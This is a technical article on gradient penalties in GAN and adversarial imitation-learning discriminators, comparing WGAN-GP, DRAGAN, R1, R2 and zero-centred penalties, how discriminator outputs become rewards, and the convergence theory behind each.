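# Gradient penalties on imitation-learning discriminators and learned reward functions

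## How a discriminator becomes a reward, and why its slope matters

Imitation learning trains a controller, called a policy, from recordings of an expert (a person or a program) doing a task. The policy gets no score for its own attempts, so adversarial imitation learning trains a second neural network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's. The discriminator's output becomes the policy's reward, which is higher the more confidently the discriminator classifies the behaviour as the expert's.

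A gradient penalty is an extra term in the discriminator's training loss that limits how steeply the network's output changes with its input. Researchers borrowed it from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a discriminator in much the same way. It is now a common default. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), for example, regularises the discriminator with one unless it states otherwise. The penalty is computed at a set of points, which can be expert samples, policy samples or points in between, and it directly limits the steepness only at those points.

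The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning on the recordings to predict the expert's action in each situation. Its weakness is that a small mistake takes the policy into a situation the expert never met, where its next prediction is worse, and the errors compound. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by inferring a cost function that explains the expert's behaviour, but many of its algorithms must solve a whole reinforcement-learning problem each time they adjust the cost. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaced that inner problem with small alternating steps. Its method, GAIL, is the template for nearly everything that follows.

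### The adversarial loop

At each moment the policy observes a state $s$ (say, a robot's joint angles and velocities) and picks an action $a$ (say, motor torques). The discriminator's input $x$ is usually the pair $(s, a)$, or a pair of successive states when the recordings contain no actions. Training then goes round a loop:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the inputs $x$ that it produces.
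2. Adjust the discriminator $D$ so that its output moves towards 1 on expert samples and towards 0 on policy samples.
3. Compute a reward for each policy sample from the discriminator's output.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning so that the expected sum of these rewards goes up.
5. Go back to step 1.

Each round of GAIL takes one gradient step on the discriminator and one policy step, with a constraint that keeps the new policy close to the previous one.

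Step 2 minimises the binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a two-class classifier:

$$L(D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_E}[\log D(x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_\pi}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

Here $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the distributions of inputs that the expert and the policy produce. Papers differ on which samples they label 1. Ho and Ermon label the policy's samples 1, while *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) labels the expert's samples 1, as in the formula above. From here on, $D$ near 1 means "expert".

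At any one input $x$, the discriminator's loss is $-\rho_E \log D - \rho_\pi \log(1-D)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the optimal discriminator, $D^* = \rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$. The network computes $D$ by passing an unbounded number, the logit $h$, through the sigmoid function, so $h = \log D - \log(1-D)$. At the optimum this equals $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, so a logit of 0 means that the expert and policy produce the input equally often, and a logit of 2 means that the expert produces it about 7.4 times as often. If the policy matched the expert exactly, the optimal logit would be 0 everywhere and the rewards would no longer distinguish between inputs.

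### Three ways to turn the output into a reward

Most implementations use one of three formulas, called surrogate rewards because they stand in for a task reward that nobody has written down.

| Surrogate reward | As a function of $h$ | $D = 0.01$ | $D = 0.5$ | $D = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log(1+e^{h})$ | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| $\log D$ | $-\log(1+e^{-h})$ | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
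| $h$ | $h$ | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 |

GAIL's reward, in the convention used here, is $-\log(1-D)$. The logit comes from a later method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). All three formulas rank inputs in the same order, but they produce different policies, partly because their signs differ. A reward that is always positive encourages the policy to keep an episode going, whatever it does in the meantime, while one that is always negative encourages it to end the episode early.

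This bias can look like successful imitation. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks. In five of the tasks, episodes vary in length and lasting longer goes with doing better. On those five, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers added an "absorbing state", which represents the end of an episode explicitly so that the discriminator can judge it too. A good part of the reward's success had come from its positive sign. The absorbing state comes from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018).

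The size of the reward can also cause trouble. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, notes that $-\log(1-D)$ grows rapidly as $D$ approaches 1, so a small change in $D$ produces a large change in reward, and it describes a method that caps the reward. However, Orsini and colleagues found only small gains from clipping this particular reward. As a function of $h$, the same reward has a slope that never exceeds 1, so its growth looks steep only when plotted against $D$.

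### On-policy and off-policy training

An on-policy method updates the policy only with samples from the current policy and then throws them away. GAIL works this way and needs many samples. Ho and Ermon report that imitation took about as many environment samples as training the experts with the true reward. An off-policy method keeps past samples in a replay buffer and reuses them. Kostrikov and colleagues cut the number of environment interactions by an average factor of 10 this way. In a large comparison by Orsini and colleagues, three off-policy algorithms also needed far fewer samples than the one nearly on-policy algorithm tested.

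Replay also changes what the discriminator compares the expert with. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) studies an off-policy algorithm that takes its negative examples from the replay buffer. The second expectation in the loss then runs over the replay distribution $\beta$, a mixture of what past policies did, and the optimal logit becomes $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\beta)$. A logit of 0 therefore means that the expert produces the input as often as the stored mixture does, not as often as the current policy does. The algorithm also recomputes a stored transition's reward with the newest discriminator each time it draws that transition, so the reward for the same transition can change during training.

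A method that replays old samples to its discriminator is not necessarily off-policy in the usual sense. *TAD* (2026), a method for distilling robot policies from a teacher's trajectories, trains its discriminator this way but updates the policy from the current batch alone.

### Support, slope and the cliff between two plateaus

The support of a distribution is the region of input space where its samples fall. In imitation learning, the expert's samples cover very little of that space. The standard setup of Blondé and colleagues uses ten demonstrations, each thinned to about 50 transitions, which gives roughly 500 points. For Humanoid, the hardest of their simulated bodies, a state has 376 numbers and an action has 17, so those points lie in a 393-dimensional space. A policy that has just begun to learn will rarely produce state-action pairs near any of them.

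The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant. A function $f$ is $k$-Lipschitz if $|f(x)-f(y)| \le k\,\|x-y\|$ for every pair of inputs, so it never changes by more than $k$ units per unit of distance. Local Lipschitz continuity requires such a bound only within a given region. For example, $f(x)=x^2$ is 2-Lipschitz between 0 and 1 and 20-Lipschitz between 0 and 10, but no single constant works on the whole line. For a differentiable function, the bound is equivalent to a gradient norm of at most $k$ throughout the region, provided the region has no holes or gaps. If the region consists of two separate pieces, a function can have zero gradient on both and still take a different value on each.

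Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that a perfect discriminator can have this shape. Suppose the two supports lie in closed, bounded sets a distance $\delta > 0$ apart. Widening each set by $\delta/3$ leaves a gap of $\delta/3$ between them. There is then a smooth function that equals 1 throughout the widened expert set and 0 throughout the widened policy set. It classifies every sample correctly with zero loss, and its gradient is zero at every sample. The function changes only in the gap, where its average slope between the two nearest points is $3/\delta$, which grows as the supports get closer. A companion theorem covers supports that cross, as long as both are surfaces of lower dimension than the space around them and do not line up.

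Their experiment suggests that trained discriminators reach perfect accuracy quickly. They froze an image generator after 1, 10 and 25 epochs of training and trained a discriminator from scratch against each version. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the 25-epoch generator, which already produced good pictures.

A flat discriminator stops an image generator from learning, because the generator learns by differentiating through it. Reinforcement learning normally uses only the reward's value, not its gradient, and when Blondé and colleagues mixed the reward's gradient into the policy update, it brought no improvement. A flat discriminator still harms a policy, because reinforcement learning works by comparing outcomes, and if every sample the policy can currently produce earns the same reward, there is no difference to learn from. *Noise-conditioned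 Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure in imitation learning, where a perfect discriminator leaves the policy with zero or constant rewards. The paper is promoting a competing, non-adversarial method, and part of its case is an illustration in a two-dimensional maze and a walking policy whose performance fluctuated during training, but the reasoning does not depend on either.

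In a made-up one-dimensional example, the policy's samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the expert's between 2 and 3. One discriminator, the cliff, has a logit of −5 up to 1.4, which climbs to +5 by 1.6 and stays there. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$, every policy sample gets about 0.007, so moving from 0.1 to 0.9, towards the expert, gains nothing. A second discriminator, the ramp, has logit $h = 4(x-1.5)$. Its reward rises from 0.002 at 0 to 0.127 at 1, so the policy gains by moving towards the expert. Both discriminators separate the samples perfectly, but the cross-entropy is about 0.007 per sample for the cliff and 0.032 for the ramp, so plain training favours the cliff.

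This is a worst case, because in practice discriminators take only a few gradient steps per round and stop well short of the optimum, while the policy keeps changing. GAIL's original objective had no gradient penalty, yet the policies Ho and Ermon trained on the harder simulated bodies still almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. So although a cliff can lower the discriminator's loss, only experiments can show how often it spoils training.

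### The general penalty

Gradient penalties add a term to the discriminator's loss. In a slightly generalised version of the notation of Blondé and colleagues, the total is

$$L(D) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\zeta}\big[(\|\nabla_x f(x)\|-k)^2\big]$$

The gradient is taken with respect to the input $x$, not the network's weights, so its norm is the local steepness of $f$ at that point. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much steepness counts against classification error. That leaves three choices:

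- **The function $f$.** It can be the probability $D$, as in the formula that Blondé and colleagues print, or the logit $h$. The sigmoid squashes large logits, so a steep $h$ can go with a nearly flat $D$.
- **The target norm $k$.** A target of 0 pulls the function towards flatness, and a target of 1 pulls it towards a fixed slope.
- **The penalty distribution $\zeta$.** This is where the points come from. WGAN-GP, the best-known penalty, draws them from segments between expert and policy samples, and R1 uses the expert samples alone.

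In the one-dimensional example, take $f = h$ and $k = 0$. If $\zeta$ consists of the expert and policy samples, the penalty before weighting is 0 for the cliff and 16 for the ramp, so it favours the cliff, which gives the policy no slope to follow. If $\zeta$ consists of random points on segments between the two groups, about a tenth of them land on the steep strip, and the penalty is roughly 260 for the cliff and 16 for the ramp. Neither choice of $\zeta$ puts any points at input 7, but a policy that explores may well get there, and the network will still output a reward there.

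Real networks are more constrained than this drawing implies, because the same weights set the output everywhere. Reducing the slope at one point also changes the function at others, in ways the formula does not specify. The open question is what each choice of $f$, $k$ and $\zeta$ determines about the reward where there are no data, and how much it leaves to the network's extrapolation.

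## The main gradient penalties and the theory behind each

In the GAN papers that introduced the main penalties, real images correspond to expert samples and generated images to policy samples. The table gives each penalty in the notation of the general formula, where $f$ is the network's output.

| Penalty | Term in the loss | Sampled points | Target norm | Motivating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
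| WGAN-GP | $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[(\lVert\nabla f\rVert-1)^2]$ | Random points on segments between real and generated samples | 1 | The best function for measuring Wasserstein distance has slope 1 between optimally paired points |
| One-sided WGAN-GP | $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\lVert\nabla f\rVert-1)^2]$ | Same as WGAN-GP | At most 1 | A 1-Lipschitz function has slope at most 1 |
| DRAGAN | $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[(\lVert\nabla f\rVert-1)^2]$ | Real samples plus random noise | 1 | No-regret learning converges in convex-concave games |
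| R1 | $\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2]$ | Real samples | 0 | Training converges near a perfect generator |
| R2 | $\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2]$ | Generated samples | 0 | Same as R1 |
| Zero-centred interpolation | $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2]$ | Same as WGAN-GP | 0 | The ideal discriminator flattens as the two distributions meet |

The factor of one half in R1 and R2 is a convention, but it matters when comparing values of $\lambda$ between papers.

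### WGAN-GP and the slope of 1

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total cost of reshaping one into the other, where moving a unit of probability a distance $d$ costs $d$. The cheapest way to do it is the optimal transport plan, which pairs generated points with the real points they should move to. By a duality theorem, the same distance is also the answer to a search over functions:

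$$W = \max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[f(x)]$$

A Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) trains its discriminator to find this $f$, so it must keep the network 1-Lipschitz. The first version clipped every weight to a small interval. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) showed that clipping pushes the network towards very simple functions. In the paper's 12-layer test network, the gradient also grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at each of the three clipping thresholds tried. The paper's replacement, WGAN-GP, picks a real sample $x$, a generated sample $\tilde{x}$ and a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, and penalises the squared difference between the gradient norm and 1 at $\hat{x} = \epsilon x + (1-\epsilon)\tilde{x}$. All the paper's experiments used $\lambda = 10$.

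The target of 1 comes from a proposition about the optimal $f$. If the transport plan pairs a generated point $x$ with a real point $y$, then $f(y)-f(x)=\|y-x\|$, the largest rise a 1-Lipschitz function can make over that distance. So $f$ must rise at a rate of exactly 1 along the whole segment from $x$ to $y$. Since its gradient norm cannot exceed 1, the gradient there has norm 1 and points toward $y$. The proposition assumes that the space is closed and bounded, that $f$ is differentiable at the points in question, and that the plan never pairs a point with itself.

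However, the algorithm pairs real and generated samples at random instead of computing the transport plan. Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* that the proposition gives no basis for a slope of 1 between arbitrary pairs.

In a made-up example, the real samples are at 0 and 10 and the generated samples are at 1 and 11. The optimal plan pairs 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, so the theorem fixes the slope only on those two short segments. Random pairing also joins 0 to 11 and 10 to 1, which puts about 45% of the penalty's sample points between 1 and 10. The straight line $f(x)=1-x$ has zero penalty. So does a function that falls from 1 to 0 over the first segment, climbs to 9 at $x=10$ and falls to 8 at $x=11$ (leaving aside its corners). Both functions are optimal for the Wasserstein objective, but at 5.5 the first gives −4.5 and the second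 +4.5. Between 1 and 10, the penalty fixes the steepness of the slope but not its sign, so the two functions, used as rewards, would send a policy in opposite directions there.

Gulrajani and colleagues justify the sampling scheme by saying that they cannot enforce the constraint everywhere, and that enforcing it along these lines seemed sufficient and worked well. Their evidence that it worked well is fairly strong. They drew 200 random network architectures and trained each on small ImageNet pictures, once with the standard GAN loss and once with WGAN-GP. Only WGAN-GP reached an Inception score (a measure of image quality and variety) of 5 on 147 architectures, both methods reached it on 42, and the standard loss was never the only one to reach it. They warn that they designed the set of architectures to demonstrate a regime where their method succeeds.

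It is less clear how well the penalty enforces the Lipschitz constraint. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) argues that the penalty acts only at the sampled points and leaves significant parts of the support unexamined. Early in training, when generated samples are poor, the interpolated points can also lie far from the real data. *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that standard methods failed to enforce the constraint in its experiments, though the paper was presenting a competing algorithm.

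The one-sided version penalises only slopes above 1. This is closer to the definition of a 1-Lipschitz function, which can be flat. In the example above, a function that stays at 0 from 1 to 10 is also optimal, and only the two-sided version penalises it. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) argues for the one-sided form and reports more stable learning that depends less on the choice of $\lambda$. Gulrajani and colleagues had compared the two forms on 174 architectures and counted 100 wins for the two-sided form and 77 for the one-sided form (the printed counts add up to 177). They call the difference statistically insignificant and expect the one-sided form to do better in some settings.

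### DRAGAN and noise around the real data

Kodali and colleagues start from game theory instead of transport. A learning algorithm has "no regret" if, over many rounds, its average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game use such algorithms, their average choices converge to an equilibrium. The theorem requires the game's value to be convex in one player's parameters and concave in the other's, over closed, bounded and convex sets. Deep networks violate these conditions, as Kodali and colleagues acknowledge, and training can then cycle or settle in a bad local equilibrium.

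So the theorem motivates the approach, but the penalty itself comes from an observation. When a generator collapsed to producing only a few kinds of image, the discriminator often had very steep gradients around some of the real samples. DRAGAN therefore adds noise $\delta$ to real samples and penalises the gradient there:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{real},\ \delta\sim N(0,cI)}\big[(\|\nabla_x D(x+\delta)\|-k)^2\big]$$

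Most of their experiments used a $\lambda$ of about 10 and a target $k$ of 1. They first tried a target of 0 and found it brittle, because too much weight on the penalty made the discriminator give a real image and its noisy copy the same probability of being real. A nonzero target assumes that a noisy copy should look less real than the original. That holds for images, since random pixel noise almost never produces another natural image. It is less obvious for robot motion, where a slightly different joint angle may be just as good.

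*Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) connects the penalty to the theory by describing how it keeps the discriminator close to linear around the data, and linear functions form a convex set. Kodali and colleagues also argue for applying the penalty around the real data because that region stays fixed, while a penalty that depends on generated samples acts in a different place each round as the samples change.

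Across 100 random architectures, DRAGAN reached an average final Inception score of 3.70, compared with 3.49 for WGAN-GP and 2.91 for a GAN trained without a penalty. Scores varied between architectures by much more than these differences. On a standard architecture that already trained well, the unpenalised GAN scored slightly higher than DRAGAN (6.99 against 6.90).

### R1, R2 and the Dirac-GAN

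*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies whether GAN training converges to the correct solution once it gets close. Its test case, the Dirac-GAN, is simple enough to solve by hand. All the real data are at 0, and the generator puts all its samples at a single point $\theta$. The discriminator's logit is a straight line through the origin, $h(x)=\psi x$. The only equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator is flat.

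With the standard cross-entropy loss, real samples labelled 1 and very small learning steps, the two parameters move as

$$\dot\theta = \sigma(\psi\theta)\,\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = -\sigma(\psi\theta)\,\theta$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and a dot means rate of change. The factor $\sigma(\psi\theta)$ comes from the derivative of the loss and equals 1/2 at the equilibrium. Multiplying the first equation by $\theta$ and the second by $\psi$ and adding them gives zero, so $\theta^2+\psi^2$ never changes and the pair moves around a circle forever. If the generator starts at $\theta=1$ with a flat discriminator, for example, the discriminator develops a negative slope, which pushes the generator towards 0. By the time the generator gets there, the slope has reached its steepest value, −1, and carries the generator on to −1.

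The eigenvalues of the system near the equilibrium give the same answer. For small $\theta$ and $\psi$, the matrix of the motion is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & \tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues $\pm\tfrac{i}{2}$. An imaginary part means rotation, a negative real part means decay towards the equilibrium, and here the real part is zero. Real training takes finite steps, which makes things a little worse: if both players update at the same time, every step moves the pair further out.

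Now add the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\psi^2$ to the discriminator's loss. The second equation gains a term $-\lambda\psi$, the bottom-right entry of the matrix becomes $-\lambda$, and the eigenvalues become

$$-\frac{\lambda}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\lambda^2}{4}-\frac14}$$

For $\lambda=0.2$, the eigenvalues are about $-0.1\pm0.49i$. The parameter pair still rotates, but each full turn brings it to about 28% of its previous distance from the equilibrium. At $\lambda=1$ the rotation disappears. Increasing the penalty further slows convergence. At $\lambda=10$, the slower eigenvalue is about $-0.025$, so convergence takes roughly four times as long as at $\lambda=0.2$. These values are specific to the toy problem and don't indicate how to set $\lambda$ for a real network.

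WGAN-GP does not converge on the same problem. Its penalty becomes $\frac{\lambda}{2}(|\psi|-1)^2$, which pushes the slope towards 1 or −1 even when the generator is exactly right. Close to the equilibrium, the strength of this push stays at about $\lambda$ however small $\theta$ and $\psi$ are, so the steps never shrink and the parameters cannot converge. The result assumes a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update. Mescheder and colleagues suggest that keeping the discriminator exactly optimal might restore convergence, and they note that WGAN-GP has still worked well in practice. A similar argument applies to DRAGAN.

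The Dirac-GAN is evidence about the target norm but not about where to apply the penalty. Its discriminator is linear, so it has the same slope everywhere, and a penalty at the real point, the generated point or anywhere between them gives the same term $\frac{\lambda}{2}\psi^2$.

Mescheder and colleagues then prove a general theorem for R1 and R2. With either penalty and small enough learning rates, gradient descent converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. The proof assumes that

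- the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator at equilibrium is 0 in a neighbourhood of the data;
- the loss has a nonzero first derivative and a negative second derivative at 0, as cross-entropy does;
- the equilibria form smooth surfaces in parameter space, and the discriminator is expressive enough to detect any departure of the generator from the data distribution.

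The theorem covers data on lower-dimensional surfaces, where unpenalised training can fail. The classification loss does not force the discriminator to be flat in directions that leave the surface, so its slope there can keep pushing the generator off the data. R1 removes that slope using only real samples, which are enough because the generated samples lie in the same place at equilibrium.

In two-dimensional experiments, R1 and R2 performed about equally well, and slightly better than WGAN-GP or no penalty. R1 also gave stable training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where training without a penalty quickly collapsed. None of this guarantees that training reaches the neighbourhood where the theorem applies.

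### Flat at the samples, steep between them

*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) analyzes training on a finite dataset. Two finite sets of continuous samples almost surely have no point in common, even if they come from the same distribution, so a powerful enough discriminator can always separate them, however good the generator is.

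They call a discriminator $\epsilon$-optimal if it gives every real sample a probability of at least $\frac12+\frac\epsilon2$ and every generated sample at most $\frac12-\frac\epsilon2$. This is a weak requirement, and they show that a network with one hidden layer can meet it. As a generated sample $y$ approaches a real sample $x$, the two outputs still differ by at least $\epsilon$, so the average slope between the points is at least $\epsilon/\|x-y\|$. With $\epsilon=0.2$ and a distance of 0.01, this lower bound is 20, and it grows without limit as the points get closer.

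The gradient can nevertheless be zero at both samples, as it was for the cliff in the earlier one-dimensional example. A penalty evaluated only at the samples then does not penalize the rise between them. Thanh-Tung and colleagues conclude that neither R1 nor R2 stops the discriminator from overfitting to its samples.

They also criticise WGAN-GP's target gradient norm of 1. A slope of 1 along a whole segment lets the output change by as much as the segment's length, and random samples in high dimensions are far apart. So a discriminator can satisfy the penalty and still separate its training samples almost perfectly.

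Their alternative keeps WGAN-GP's interpolated points but changes the target to 0. They argue that as the two distributions converge, the ideal discriminator's output tends to 1/2 everywhere on the data. Its gradient along any path inside the supports should then tend to 0, and so should the difference between its outputs at the two ends. For a fixed total penalty, the output rises most along a path when the slope is constant, so this penalty favours gradual changes over abrupt ones.

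This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, it describes the end of training. While the distributions are still far apart, the ideal discriminator's output should differ greatly between the two ends of each path, and the penalty works against that difference. With an infinite $\lambda$, the discriminator would not discriminate at all. Second, the theory requires paths inside the supports, but the implementation uses straight lines, which may pass through regions where neither distribution has samples. The convergence claim has no separate proof and extends the argument for R1 and R2. Because the new penalty also flattens the discriminator at both ends of each line, the generator should not be pushed away from the data.

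The new penalty did better than the alternatives in experiments run by its inventors. On handwritten digits, with five discriminator updates per generator update, a GAN with the new penalty produced recognisable digits after 1,000 iterations, while versions with other penalties or none had learned nothing after 10,000. On ImageNet, it scored consistently higher than a GAN with a zero-centred penalty on samples only, and both scored well above WGAN-GP.

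### Current GAN practice and the cost of a penalty

Recent GANs mostly still push the discriminator's gradient towards zero at the samples themselves, but they do so at both real and generated samples. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, tested this on a dataset with 1,000 distinct kinds of image. With R1 alone, training diverged early under both the classic loss and a newer "relativistic" loss, which scores each generated sample relative to a real one. Changing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100 did not prevent this for the relativistic loss. Each time training diverged, the discriminator's gradient at the generated samples exploded. Adding R2 made training stable under both losses, and the relativistic version then produced all 1,000 kinds of image.

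Huang and colleagues also prove local convergence for the relativistic loss with R1 or R2 alone, so their experiment shows that a local guarantee can be of little use in practice. Early in training, the generator is far from the data, and flattening the discriminator at real samples has little effect on its slope at generated ones.

The result supports only half of Thanh-Tung and colleagues' argument. It confirms that a discriminator can be flat at the penalised points and very steep elsewhere, but adding R2 fixed the problem even though R1 and R2 together still leave the space between the samples unpenalised. One likely reason is that the generated samples keep moving, so R2 acts on new points in every round, and a real network cannot easily be very steep only in the remaining gaps.

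All these penalties take more computation and memory than an ordinary loss term, because the program must differentiate the output with respect to the input and then differentiate the norm of that gradient with respect to the weights. This "double backpropagation" needs second derivatives and must keep the intermediate results of both passes in memory. WGAN-GP and zero-centred interpolation also have to run the network on points that are not in the training batch. On a standard image benchmark, Gulrajani and colleagues' method took longer to converge than an ordinary GAN, partly because it trains the discriminator five times per generator update.

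Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, avoid second derivatives with a finite-difference approximation. They add a little Gaussian noise to a sample and measure how much the output changes:

$$\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2 \approx \mathbb{E}_n\left[\frac{\big(f(x+\epsilon n)-f(x)\big)^2}{\epsilon^2}\right], \qquad n\sim N(0,I),\ \epsilon=0.01$$

For small $\epsilon$, the bracketed expression is the squared slope in the random direction $n$, and its average over directions is the squared gradient norm. A single draw is a noisy estimate, with a standard deviation about 1.4 times its mean. They apply R1 and R2 in this form to a quarter of each batch and report no loss of performance.

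The extra computation is probably less of a concern in imitation learning than in image generation. Even the Humanoid discriminator takes only 393 numbers as input, while an image discriminator may take hundreds of thousands. Batch normalisation is a more practical concern, because it makes the output for one sample depend on the others in the batch. The penalty requires each output to depend only on its own input, so Gulrajani and colleagues leave batch normalisation out of the discriminator.

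### From generators to policies

If a GAN generator maximises a surrogate reward $r(h)$, its update is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[r'(h)\left(\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_x h(G_\theta(z))\right]$$

where $G_\theta(z)$ is the sample that the generator makes from random noise $z$. The gradient $\nabla_x h$ is the same quantity that the penalty controls. A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually receives an update of the form

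$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\big]$$

where the advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much better the rewards after an action turned out than the policy's average. This update does not contain $\nabla_x h$.

The convergence theorem for R1 and R2 covers the first kind of update, so it does not carry over. Its other assumptions are also doubtful in imitation learning. An agent may be unable to reproduce the expert's distribution exactly because its body or network differs from the expert's. Its policy also starts far from the expert, where a local guarantee does not apply. Off-policy methods depart further from the proof's setting because they draw generated samples from the replay distribution rather than the current policy.

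Part of the mechanism may still apply. Suppose an episode lasts one step and the discriminator's input is just the action, which the policy draws from a Gaussian with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $s$. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to $\theta$ is then the average slope of the reward over the policy's noise. With the Dirac-GAN's discriminator and $h$ as the reward, this average is $\psi$, so the policy moves in much the same way as the generator did. The noise also damps the discriminator's motion by adding a term of about $-\frac{s^2}{4}\psi$, as a small penalty with $\lambda=s^2/4$ would. Mescheder and colleagues find a similar stabilising effect when they add noise to the samples of a GAN.

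This calculation leaves out most of what makes imitation hard. In a real task, the input usually includes the state, and the policy affects later states only through physics that the training algorithm cannot differentiate. The algorithm must also estimate long-run reward from noisy samples.

Results about the discriminator alone apply more reliably here, because they do not depend on how the second set of samples was produced. For example, the $\epsilon/\|x-y\|$ bound also holds for policy samples. However, a steep slope does a different kind of harm. Suppose the discriminator gives an expert sample a probability of 0.6 and a nearby policy sample 0.4. If those probabilities stay fixed as the samples get closer, the gradient that a generator would receive can grow without limit. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$, the policy receives rewards of 0.92 and 0.51, a gap of 0.41 at any distance. These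 inconsistent rewards for nearly identical behaviour are a real but bounded problem.

The slope-1 proposition also concerns only the discriminator, but it applies to the Wasserstein objective, and most imitation methods train with cross-entropy. If the expert's samples follow a Gaussian with mean 3 and the policy's follow a Gaussian with mean 0, both with variance 1, the optimal logit under cross-entropy is $3x-4.5$, which has slope 3. If the policy matches the expert, the optimal slope is 0. A target slope of 1 is therefore wrong in both cases. With cross-entropy, WGAN-GP acts as a general limit on steepness, which the transport theorem does not justify.

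## Which function and which inputs the penalty acts on

Two programs can both apply a WGAN-GP penalty with a target norm of 1 and a weight of 10 but train very different rewards. One may differentiate the probability $D$ while the other differentiates the logit $h$, or one may measure joint angles in radians and the other in degrees. Either difference changes how much the reward can vary between two given inputs.

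### Slopes of the probability, the logit and the rewards

Since $D$ is the sigmoid of $h$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla D = D(1-D)\,\nabla h$$

The factor $D(1-D)$ is largest at $D=0.5$, where it equals 1/4, and it shrinks towards 0 as the discriminator becomes confident in either direction. The two logarithmic rewards have the slopes

$$\nabla\big[-\log(1-D)\big]=\frac{\nabla D}{1-D}=D\,\nabla h,\qquad \nabla\log D=\frac{\nabla D}{D}=(1-D)\,\nabla h$$

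The table shows what follows when the gradient norm of either $D$ or $h$ is exactly 1.

| Function with slope 1 | Resulting slope of | $D=0.01$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | $h$ | 101 | 4 | 101 |
| $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | 1.01 | 2 | 100 |
| $D$ | $\log D$ | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| $h$ | $D$ | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| $h$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| $h$ | $\log D$ | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

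Keeping the slope of the logit $h$ at or below 1 also keeps the slopes of all three rewards at or below 1.
A bound of 1 on the slope of $D$ does not guarantee this, and which reward remains steep depends on the value of $D$. A discriminator also cannot meet a target slope of 1 for both $D$ and $h$ at the same point, because a slope of 1 in $D$ requires a slope of at least 4 in $h$.

The gap between the slopes of $D$ and its logit $h$ is widest where the discriminator is most confident. At $h=10$, the logit can have a slope of about 22,000 while $D$ has a slope of 1. A penalty on $D$ therefore only weakly constrains AIRL's reward, which is the logit. Zero-centred penalties on $D$ have the same weakness, because they multiply the squared logit slope by $[D(1-D)]^2$. For a given logit slope, the penalty is about 640 times smaller at $D=0.01$ than at $D=0.5$.

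### The argument for $-\log(1-D)$

Blondé and colleagues prove theorems about Lipschitz rewards because a value function learned from a steep reward can be even steeper. Their penalty acts on $D$, so they need to link the slope of $D$ to the slope of the reward, $-\log(1-D)$. If $D$ is $k$-Lipschitz, the reward's slope is at most $k/(1-D)$. An untrained policy behaves nothing like the expert, so $D$ is near 0 on its samples and the limit is close to $k$. As the policy improves, $D$ rises towards 0.5 and the limit loosens towards $2k$.

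For $\log D$, the bound is $k/D$, which grows without limit as $D$ approaches 0. The reward can therefore be steepest early in training, when the policy has learned least. Blondé and colleagues propose that this is why $\log D$ did poorly in their ablation.

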